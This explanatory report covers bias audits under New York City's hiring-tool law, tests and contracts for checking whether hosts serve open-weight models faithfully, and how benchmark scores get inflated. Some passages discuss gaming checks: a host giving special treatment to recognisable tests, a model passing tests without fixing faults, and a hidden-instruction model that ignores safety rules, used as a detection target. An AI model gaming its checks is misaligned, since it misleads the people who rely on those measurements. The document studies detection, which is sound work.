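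At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. This doesn't show that half the tools discriminate, because a ratio can be low by chance. Suppose a group of 50 applicants has the same 50% chance of selection as a very large comparison group. Its ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 6% of the time, and an audit with ten such groups has a 46% chance of at least one low ratio. Auditors could help readers by publishing the uncertainty in each ratio.

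A good ratio doesn't prove much either, because the data behind it may have little to do with the employer. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same results in reports on HireVue tools posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington. Readers often couldn't tell how much of a company's own data an audit contained, if any. Pooling can help small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful figure. But employers set different cut-offs, so a pooled result may not describe any of them.

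Auditors may use "test data" when real data are too scarce, and 16% of the reports did. Some of these auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. In one case the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Random scores will show little bias in any large sample, so such a result has no clear connection to the tool. The city's guidance leaves the choice largely to the auditor's advice, according to the law firm Littler, and also lets one audit cover several types of job.

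Some vendors and auditors nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the published version of the audit didn't show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor decided whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case where it had failed a tool.

### How much the missing data could matter

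Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. Say that a tool advanced *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and that *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

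*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the missing applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it advanced them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool advances 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and advances 50% of the most selected group. The reported ratio is 0.90. Suppose another 50 applicants gave no race. If all 50 were Black and none advanced, the Black selection rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If all 50 were Black and all advanced, the rate would be 140/250, or 56%, and the ratio would be 1.12.

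By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. But the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues also tested the assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If a fifth of the known applicants in the example are Black, only ten of the missing 50 would be. The lower limit becomes 90/210, and the ratio could fall only to 0.86. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 drops to 28%.

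Gerchick and colleagues doubt that people who withhold their race or sex resemble those who give it, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Both figures also include ratios that were below 0.8 even without accounting for missing data. They show how uncertain the audit results are, and neither is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

Auditors could narrow the range with data the employer already has. The tool scored the missing applicants too, so the employer knows how many of them advanced, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this number. If the tool advanced 25 of the 50 missing applicants in the example, it rejected the other 25. Even if all 25 of those rejected were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be at least 90/225, or 40%, and the ratio would be at least 0.80.

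### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

Nobody outside a company can tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.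 Sharma and Molamohammadi cite the same study as finding that only 5% of employers posted "required" reports, which overstates the finding because nobody knows how many employers had to post one.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a plaintiff can't start a case from results that were never published. This incentive also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. In the 13 separate reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, which could be because the tools are good or because employers publish only good results.

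### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to test it, 75% of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would catch few violations, because applicants seldom know which software assessed them or how much it affected the decision.

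The city had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. This second review was in effect a back-check on the regulator, and it shows that the city's reviews were superficial. However, the 17 are possible violations that no court has tested. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the second review can't show what companies that published nothing were doing.

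Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, performs these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised to route complaints properly, bring in technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though an agency that relies on complaints would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

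The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. On October 1 it joined two other city agencies in warning that no organisation can escape responsibility by relying on an algorithm, as Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports. These steps could affect hiring tools, but there is little sign of that yet. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's late-November survey of the department's work, covers a $131.5 million settlement over delivery workers' pay and mentions no case under Local Law 144.

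The required figures appear not to have changed. In August 2026, the department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amended rule and no central collection of audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect city employees and does not change private employers' audits.

A change in state law may matter more. In December 2025 New York amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* expects more claims of this kind under state law, while federal agencies are turning away from them. That gives employers more reason both to fix a tool with a low ratio and to avoid publishing the ratio.

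### What auditors want to change

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that an auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing which applicants were the best. Measuring accuracy would require data on their later job performance, which nobody observes for people the employer turned away. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, welcome the law as a first step but call the ratio limited and misleading on its own.

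Vendors also reasonably complain that, although they control the software, they often can't see who applies or how each customer sets its cut-off, so they may be unable to produce the figure that matters. Employers usually know the cut-off but can't examine the software, so an audit of real decisions needs information from both. The law doesn't require vendors to provide theirs.

The simplest improvement is to calculate the impact ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Where there is no fixed cut-off, Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, propose using either the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates whose ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.75, the average was 0.83, which would also have hidden the problem, but the share was only 65%, which would have revealed it. The average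 includes many cut-offs that no employer would choose, and Filippi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the likely ones. Gerchick and colleagues similarly want audits to show gaps across the whole range of scores.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would also limit audits to data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York, and would drop the 2% exclusion. Recent data would help only until the vendor next changed the tool, so Sharma and Molamohammadi call for continuous monitoring. Gerchick and colleagues want each audit to name the tool's version, so that readers can at least tell whether a change in the ratio might come from a change in the software.

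Auditors mostly work with data that their clients supply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that the regulator rerun a small random share of audited systems in depth, together with the developer and the auditor. They also propose testing whether a decision changes when only the applicant's group is changed. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the reruns would expose invented data, but recalculating the scoring rate would still miss the gap among the top 20 applicants. Audit firms would gain business from several of these proposals, but Gerchick and colleagues, two at a civil liberties group and the rest at universities, ask for many of the same things.

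Some auditors want audits to include more than numbers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts the methods of financial auditing, in which the auditor checks a company against written criteria and reaches a formal conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues support clear guidelines for such conclusions, which would make it harder for an auditor to set its own definition of "passed".

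If the city adopted 0.8 as a passing mark while keeping the median test, vendors would have a much stronger reason to equalise scores around the median, but little new reason to look at who gets interviews. The city would do better to correct the measure before setting a passing mark.

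## Checking and paying companies that host another developer's model

A company that hosts another developer's model should give answers as good as those from the developer's own copy. That gives anyone checking the host a clearer standard than New York's auditors have, because those auditors have no perfect hiring tool to compare with the one they are checking. Customers can still find it hard to tell whether the host's answers are as good.

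Kimi K3, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a typical case. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's business customers can use K3 through Microsoft's cloud platform, but a separate company, Fireworks AI, runs it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found seven hosts selling K3 through one marketplace on the day of the release. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $15 per million tokens of its answers.

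Customers can compare prices and measure response times, but they can't see the host's copy of the model or the settings the host uses. They therefore can't observe *fidelity*, which is how closely the hosted model behaves like the original.

### How a host can save money

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. *Quantisation* means storing these numbers less precisely, much like rounding 0.7392 to 0.74. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A host that quantises a model needs fewer chips to run it, can often answer faster, and keeps the money it saves. But rounding slightly changes every calculation, and the errors can build up over a long answer.

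Developers quantise models too. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes of files, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot must have stored most of them at low precision itself. Customers have reason to complain when a host compresses a model further than its developer did without telling them.

The harm from quantisation varies a lot. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their 8-bit versions. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits, and it scored higher at 8 bits on a test of graduate-level science. The 8-billion-parameter version dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test.

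Heavier compression can do far more damage. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the firm Artificial Analysis gave 30 competition mathematics problems to one OpenAI model at 11 hosts, 32 times each. The median score was 93.3% at six of the hosts and 36.7% at the worst, CompactifAI. CompactifAI openly advertised its models as highly compressed, but it also advertised that they kept their original accuracy, which a customer could not have checked from the price list.

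### What power the developer has over hosts

Most hosts of published models are not the developer's contractors. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, in July 2025 under a licence that let anyone run it and sell access. The only special condition was that very large products had to display the model's name. A host could therefore serve a badly degraded K2 without breaking any promise to Moonshot. Moonshot could publish comparisons, sell a better service itself and help hosts fix their systems, but it couldn't force hosts to fix them.

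K3's licence gives Moonshot AI more control. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence mentions "certified inference partners" but sets no fidelity standard, so any such standard would have to be in the separate agreements.

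Those agreements may be mainly about money. In August 2026 Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage, and one unresolved issue was how to audit the number of tokens hosts bill for. A token audit would check that Moonshot gets its share, but it wouldn't measure the quality of the answers.

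Revenue sharing could make quality worse, because the host gives up part of its sales but keeps everything it saves by cutting quality. Suppose that running K3 at the intended precision costs a host an extra $1 million a year and brings in $1.2 million of extra sales. Without revenue sharing, the host gains $200,000 by running at that precision. If it has to give Moonshot 30% of its sales, it keeps only $840,000 of the extra revenue and loses $160,000. A developer that takes a share of revenue therefore has a greater need for a quality condition in the contract.

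### Moonshot's first vendor verifier

Moonshot began testing hosts when it had almost no legal power over them. It explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and that it wanted customers to consider performance as well as cost and speed when choosing one. Moonshot competes with the hosts for customers and benefits when they look bad, so it isn't an outside auditor. But it published its test, so hosts and customers can run it themselves.

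The first version concentrated on *tool calls*. When a model needs to search the web, for example, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the search tool and the words to look up. The host's software reads this request and runs the search. The verifier measured two things:

- *Trigger similarity* is how well the hosted model matches Moonshot's own service in deciding when to call a tool. *Precision* is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also made one. *Recall* is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. The verifier combines them into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
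- *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the required format and name a tool that is actually available.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows both measures at work. vLLM is free software for running language models, and many hosts use it. An engineer ran K2 on vLLM, sent it the verifier's 4,000 requests, found and fixed several faults, and then repeated the test. The post gives most of the figures in the table. The first two percentages for schema accuracy, and the upper limit on the initial F1 score, follow from its counts.

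| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before fixes | vLLM after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| Trigger similarity (F1) | Reference | At most 33% | 84% |

Schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, although the number of valid tool calls more than quadrupled. A customer judging by schema accuracy alone would have preferred the broken system, which rarely attempted a tool call. Trigger similarity corrects for this because a host can't raise it by making fewer calls.

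Even a host that runs the model faithfully won't reach 100% on trigger similarity. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may call a tool on one attempt and answer directly on the next. EvalScope's *k2_verifier*, a guide to running the test, gives a rough pass mark of 73% for a later K2 model.

### Most of the explained gaps were mistakes

The engineer traced the failures on vLLM to three mismatches between vLLM and the files that Moonshot had published with K2:

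1. A model needs a marker in its input to show that its own turn has begun. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those settings that a model's files explicitly declared, and Moonshot's files didn't declare the one that adds the marker. K2 then often continued the conversation as plain text and called no tool.
2. When an earlier message in a conversation was empty, vLLM converted it to a different data format. K2's template couldn't read that format and inserted a piece of computer code into the conversation.
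3. vLLM discarded valid tool calls if their labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. K2 sometimes produced such labels after seeing similar ones earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service avoided the problem by renaming old labels before the model saw them.

None of these faults saved anyone money, and Moonshot fixed the first two by changing its own files. Most of the 318 invalid calls that remained occurred because K2 sometimes tries to use a tool that isn't available. Moonshot's service has an extra program that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. A host could therefore run the published model exactly as instructed and still score well below Moonshot, because the verifier compares the host with Moonshot's whole service, including parts that Moonshot hadn't published.

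Other gaps also had mundane causes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the complaints about a later model to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. In the comparison Willison describes, Microsoft's cloud scored 80% because it ran an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for more thorough reasoning. Microsoft fixed this within days, and its score rose to 93.3%. Another host, Groq, rose from 86.7% to the same score, while Amazon's unexplained low score fell slightly further.

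These cases show that a low score is poor evidence of cheating. They can't rule out cheating, because a host that cheats is unlikely to publish an account of it. The cases also fit the theory of neglect, since a host has little reason to look for faults that its customers can't see, and publishing the scores gave Microsoft a reason to look.

### The six tests of the 2026 version

In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader verifier with its model Kimi K2.6. It chose each test to expose a particular kind of fault.

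| Test | What the host's system has to do | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required settings | Wrong settings, such as the degree of randomness |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | Basic failures in handling images, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems with long answers | Memory faults and harm from quantisation that short tests miss |
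| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right time and in the right format | Tool-call errors, which add up over a long task |
| SWE-Bench | Fix faults in real software | Failures in a complete coding task |

A host must pass the first test before running the others. Moonshot hasn't published its version of the last test, because it depends on a special computing environment. Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

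Moonshot AI has also published its own scores for comparison. On the mathematics test, K2.6 averages 98.4% over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. With that many attempts, chance would rarely create a gap of much more than one percentage point between a host's score and Moonshot's. The test can therefore detect fairly small losses in accuracy, though only on this kind of problem.

Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, and it works with the makers of vLLM and similar software to fix faults at the source. It also promises to publish a table of hosts' results. Early access and shared fixes suit honest mistakes, but they would do little about a host that degrades the model on purpose. Such a host could also undermine public tests by giving special treatment to any test it recognises.

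### Testing whether a host has swapped the model

Researchers have also looked for ways to catch a host that secretly uses a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues tested the main methods and found that each misses something important.

Earlier researchers trained a program to recognise a model by its writing style. It was right about 98% of the time for models from different families and about 80% of the time for different sizes of the same model. Cai and colleagues trained similar programs on 10,000 answers per version to tell a model from its own quantised version, but the programs did no better than chance. Asking a model its name doesn't work either. In 500 attempts per model, the answers gave at most the family and the developer, and a host can instruct a model to give a false name.

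A third method compares two sets of answers, one from the host and one from a copy of the model known to be genuine. If the models are the same, answers from different sets should resemble each other as closely as answers from the same set. For large models, the test could detect quantisation when the host used the quantised version for every request. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, it did no better than chance. For small models, the test rarely worked.

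Auditors still need statistics when they turn off a model's randomness, because the same model can give different answers on different hosts. Cai and colleagues tested this with 100 questions, and the answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own copies. Different chips and software do the arithmetic in slightly different ways, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change everything after it.

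*Log probabilities*, which show how likely the model rated each word, give an auditor much more information. They respond to small changes in the weights, but they also vary somewhat between systems run by honest hosts. The auditor also depends on the host to supply them. Of 11 services that Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, four gave none and the other seven gave only a few per word.

The most secure method they discuss uses a special chip that the host can't tamper with. The chip issues signed proof of which software and weights it is running, so the customer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. In a trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by about 3% and increased the wait for the first word by 16%. Hosts would have to agree to use it, and it wouldn't guarantee good answers. Unless someone also checked the software, the chip would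 have issued the same kind of proof for the faulty vLLM system as for a working one.

### A test that looks like ordinary use

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a cheaper test whose questions look like normal traffic. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the model and then proceeds as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations and send each one to the host once.
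2. Run each prompt 100 times on the genuine copy.
3. Score every answer by how surprising its words are to the genuine copy.
4. For each prompt, find where the host's answer ranks among the 100 genuine ones.

If *m* is the number of genuine answers to a prompt, the rank is

*r* = (number with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / *m*,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so about ten of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the scale. If 25 of them fall in the top tenth, the host's answers are too surprising to have come from the same model. A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

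The table shows the results of this method and of the older one, which compares two sets of answers, using the same number of paid requests for each. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers from the wrong model between 0% and 100%, and the score is the average chance of detection. A useless test would score about 0.05, its rate of false alarms.

| What the host secretly uses | Rank test | Older test |
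|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Genuine model with hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test is good at finding hidden instructions and fairly good at finding 4-bit versions, but it misses most 8-bit ones. The 8-bit versions of these models may be nearly as good as the originals, but the test used answers of at most 30 tokens, while Moonshot relies on long answers to expose the harm from quantisation. A host could pass the rank test and still do worse on long tasks.

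Zhu and colleagues also tested real hosts. They flagged Llama at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in over 95% of trials, compared with 9% when they ran the same model themselves on a different chip. This is strong evidence that the two services differed from the reference copy, but it doesn't show that they were worse or that anyone had swapped the model on purpose. The older test also flagged a third host in every trial, largely because that host left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

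One audit requires only 100 paid requests, but the auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers on a genuine copy of the model. That is easy for the models in the table, which have at most 9 billion parameters. K3 is about 300 times as large as the largest of them, so few customers could afford to run it. Moonshot could, and it might share the reference answers with outside auditors, who would have no interest in making hosts look bad. For closed models, only the developer and the companies it has given the weights to could run the test. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the test against a host that knows how it works.

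Repeating the audit makes a false alarm more likely. If a customer tests an honest host every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 46%. The customer should therefore confirm any alarm with a second test before accusing the host or leaving.

### Paying for a second opinion

A customer could also pay for good results instead of trying to identify the model. Such a contract also works for closed models, and it penalises a host for careless mistakes as well as for substituting another model. But good evidence about quality costs money. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a buyer that sees a cheap first signal of quality and can then pay for a better one. For instance, a company that buys code can check at almost no cost whether it compiles, and can then hire a programmer to review it.

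The buyer announces in advance which first results will lead to a review and what it will pay after each possible outcome. The provider then chooses whichever model earns it the most. In the simplest example, a good model costs the provider $1 to run and produces work worth $2 to the buyer. A bad model costs nothing to run and produces nothing of value. The first result is the same for both models. A review costs $1 and always reveals which one the provider used.

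To get the good model, the buyer has to spend $1 on the review and pay the provider $1 for passing it, which leaves the buyer with nothing. If the buyer could trust the provider, the work would be worth $1 more than it cost, but checking uses up that whole gain. In ordinary economic models without a second opinion, a buyer can always keep some of the gain.

Random reviews seem to solve this, much as back-checks on a sample of readings did in Gujarat. If the buyer reviews one job in ten and pays $10 for a good result, the provider still expects $1 per job, but reviews now cost the buyer only 10 cents per job, so it keeps 90 cents. With one review in 100 and a payment of $100, it keeps 99 cents. The buyer can always keep more by reviewing less often and promising a larger payment, so there is no best contract. But few providers would accept a small chance of an enormous payment, and a buyer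 that owes $100 only if it carries out a review has a good reason to skip the review.

Garbuz and colleagues therefore consider a rule that a review can lower the payment but never raise it. In this example, the rule removes the benefit of random reviews. If the buyer reviews a fraction *p* of jobs, the provider must stand to lose at least 1/*p* dollars in a review, so the buyer has to pay at least that much for every job it doesn't review. The buyer is left with an average of 2 − 1/*p* − *p* dollars, which is never more than zero. The example leaves out that a buyer may also be able to end a valuable relationship, which is a stronger threat than withholding one fee.

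The best contract is easy to compute if the provider has only a few models to choose from, as a host usually does. If there are many models and the signals depend on each other in complicated ways, there is probably no fast way to find even a roughly good contract.

### Adaptive contracts

In March 2026 the same five researchers applied the idea to language models in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026). They call a contract *adaptive* if the result of the first check determines whether the buyer pays for a second. They prove that if the two checks are independent, the cheapest way to get the provider's best model is to reward at most one result of each check. This makes the contract short enough to write down and explain.

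Their first experiment uses existing records of how three OpenAI models answered 805 prompts. The cheap signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. The expensive one is whether people prefer it to an answer from a reference model. Saig and colleagues assume that a preferred answer is worth $2 to the buyer. The best contract works like this:

- If the answer is short, the buyer has people compare it with the reference answer and pays $0.47 if they prefer it.
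- If the answer is long, the buyer pays $0.03 without checking.

Length is useful because the cheapest of the three models tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one. Under the contract, the provider does best by using the most expensive model, and the buyer is left with $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. No provider worked under these terms, so the 14% is a calculation from past answers and an assumed value of $2.

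The second experiment concerns six models that fix software bugs. The buyer first runs two tests and can then run eight more. When tests are cheap, it should run the extra ones if both of the first two succeed. At higher prices, it should run them only if both fail, and at still higher prices it should never run them. With the available data, the best design used 3 initial tests and 17 further ones.

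### Contracts that a customer can leave at any time

Both of these models assume that the job has a fixed end, but customers can usually leave a host whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, October 2026) shows that this freedom can ruin a contract that would otherwise work. It uses results from a public leaderboard on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of software tasks at $27.03 per attempt, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05.

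Suppose a customer asks for Opus, pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. On average, it needs 1.64 attempts with Opus, which cost $44, and two with Sonnet, which cost $16. It therefore saves $28 by using Sonnet, however large the payment is. The harm to this customer may be small, though, since it gets a success either way and waits only slightly longer.

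A customer could instead promise a large payment that is due only if every task succeeds, which is the cheapest way to reward quality over a fixed period. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the record always ends with a failure, so the provider never gets paid and has no incentive to use a better model than Sonnet.

Velasevic and colleagues look for a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for the provider to run the better model it promised, no matter when the customer leaves. The buyer calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the record of successes and failures under the cheap model divided by its probability under the promised one. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. When the contract ends, the buyer pays a fixed sum if the ratio is 1 or less and nothing otherwise. In this example,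 a ratio of 1 or less means that at least about 56% of the tasks succeeded. Among contracts that work for every way the customer might leave, this one has the smallest maximum payment.

The smallest maximum payment can still be large. If a customer leaves after the first failure, the provider gets paid only if at least two tasks succeed first. This happens 37% of the time with Opus and 25% with Sonnet. The payment has to be about $436 before Opus is worth using for the provider. On average, the customer would then pay $162 for work that costs the provider $69. An honest provider would also go unpaid 63% of the time.

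The buyer can be more lenient by paying unless the ratio exceeds a higher limit. With a limit of 20, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid, no matter when the customer leaves. The same guarantee would solve the problem of false alarms in monthly audits. But a higher limit requires a larger payment, because a provider that uses the cheap model will also get paid more often.

A buyer may not know the success rates of the models a provider could use, so Velasevic and colleagues offer a version of the test that needs only the promised level of quality and the observed scores. Evidence against the provider grows whenever a score is below the promised level and shrinks whenever a score is above it. They also designed a contract to make a provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to one older model. The contract also deterred the provider from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard,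 though this isn't guaranteed in general.

These contracts require a buyer with enough bargaining power to set the terms. A host's ordinary customers pay the listed price per token, but a government department or a large company might negotiate such a contract. Moonshot could also write similar terms into the separate agreements that K3's licence requires.

### If the provider can game the quality measure

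All three contract models take as given how often each AI model passes each check. A provider that can game the check changes those numbers. Suppose the buyer pays *B* for a success on a single task. The better model costs *c* more to run and succeeds with probability *p*, while the cheaper one succeeds with probability *q*. The provider will use the better model only if

*B* ≥ *c* / (*p* − *q*).

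With the figures for Opus and Sonnet, *B* must be at least $18.98/0.11, or about $173. If the provider uses a trick to raise Sonnet's measured success rate from 50% to 60% without improving its work, the minimum rises to $1,898. If the trick raises the rate to 61%, the two models' measured success rates are equal and no payment will make the provider choose Opus. Velasevic and colleagues' formula for the smallest payment has the same structure, with the difference between the two models' possible records in place of *p* − *q*.

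The answer-length contract is especially easy to undermine because a provider can tell any model to write briefly. The buyer could then learn nothing from an answer's length about which model wrote it. More answers would also go to the expensive comparison, which would raise the buyer's costs. The comparison itself may be unreliable, because the people making it may prefer an answer that sounds confident to one that is correct.

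A second check helps most if the same trick can't fool both. In the software experiment, the further tests are the same kind as the first. They reduce noise, but a provider that has learned to pass such tests without fixing the underlying fault would pass all 20. A programmer who reads the code might notice the fault, so the buyer could send one a random sample of the work that passed its tests.

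## Public benchmarks as indicators of an AI developer's work

Few buyers can test every AI model themselves, so most shortlist models using figures that others have published. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a *leaderboard* ranks models by their scores. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a guide to choosing between the two models from the French business site Journal du Net, lists nine benchmark scores beside the prices. It also warns that developers rarely run their tests under identical conditions.

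Developers also use public benchmark scores in advertising. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI told businesses that its model Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. A lead over a rival can win customers, so developers have a reason to target the scores, which should make them less reliable measures of quality (Goodhart's law).

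### How a score can rise faster than the work improves

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if test questions leak into the training data. Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks' questions and answers are freely available. Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark right without any leak, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions from its training data. It will score 72%. Unlike the Texarkana contractors, the developer may not know about the leak, but a held-out test would prevent the inflated score here too.

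A developer can also exploit noise by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose measured scores vary by chance around the true score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the table's second column, the versions are identical copies with a true score of 1,200. In the last two columns, they are variants whose true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

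| Versions tested | Identical copies: expected best score | Real variants: expected best score | True score of the variant chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,208 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,222 | 1,211 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,228 | 1,214 |

A rival that tests a model with a true score of 1,210 once will, on average, lose to a developer that tests 27 copies of a worse model and keeps the highest score. If the variants actually differ, half of the apparent gain is genuine, because the developer has also found a better model. Retesting the chosen variant on new data removes the other half, and its score falls to about 1,214.

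The third problem is tuning a model to the graders' tastes. If voters tend to prefer long, friendly and confident answers, a developer can raise its score by making the model write that way. Collecting more votes would make selective reporting less rewarding but would not correct this distortion.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, became the best-known leaderboard based on users' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

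*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the operator let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had ten. No academic laboratory had any, which suggests that only some providers knew they could do this.

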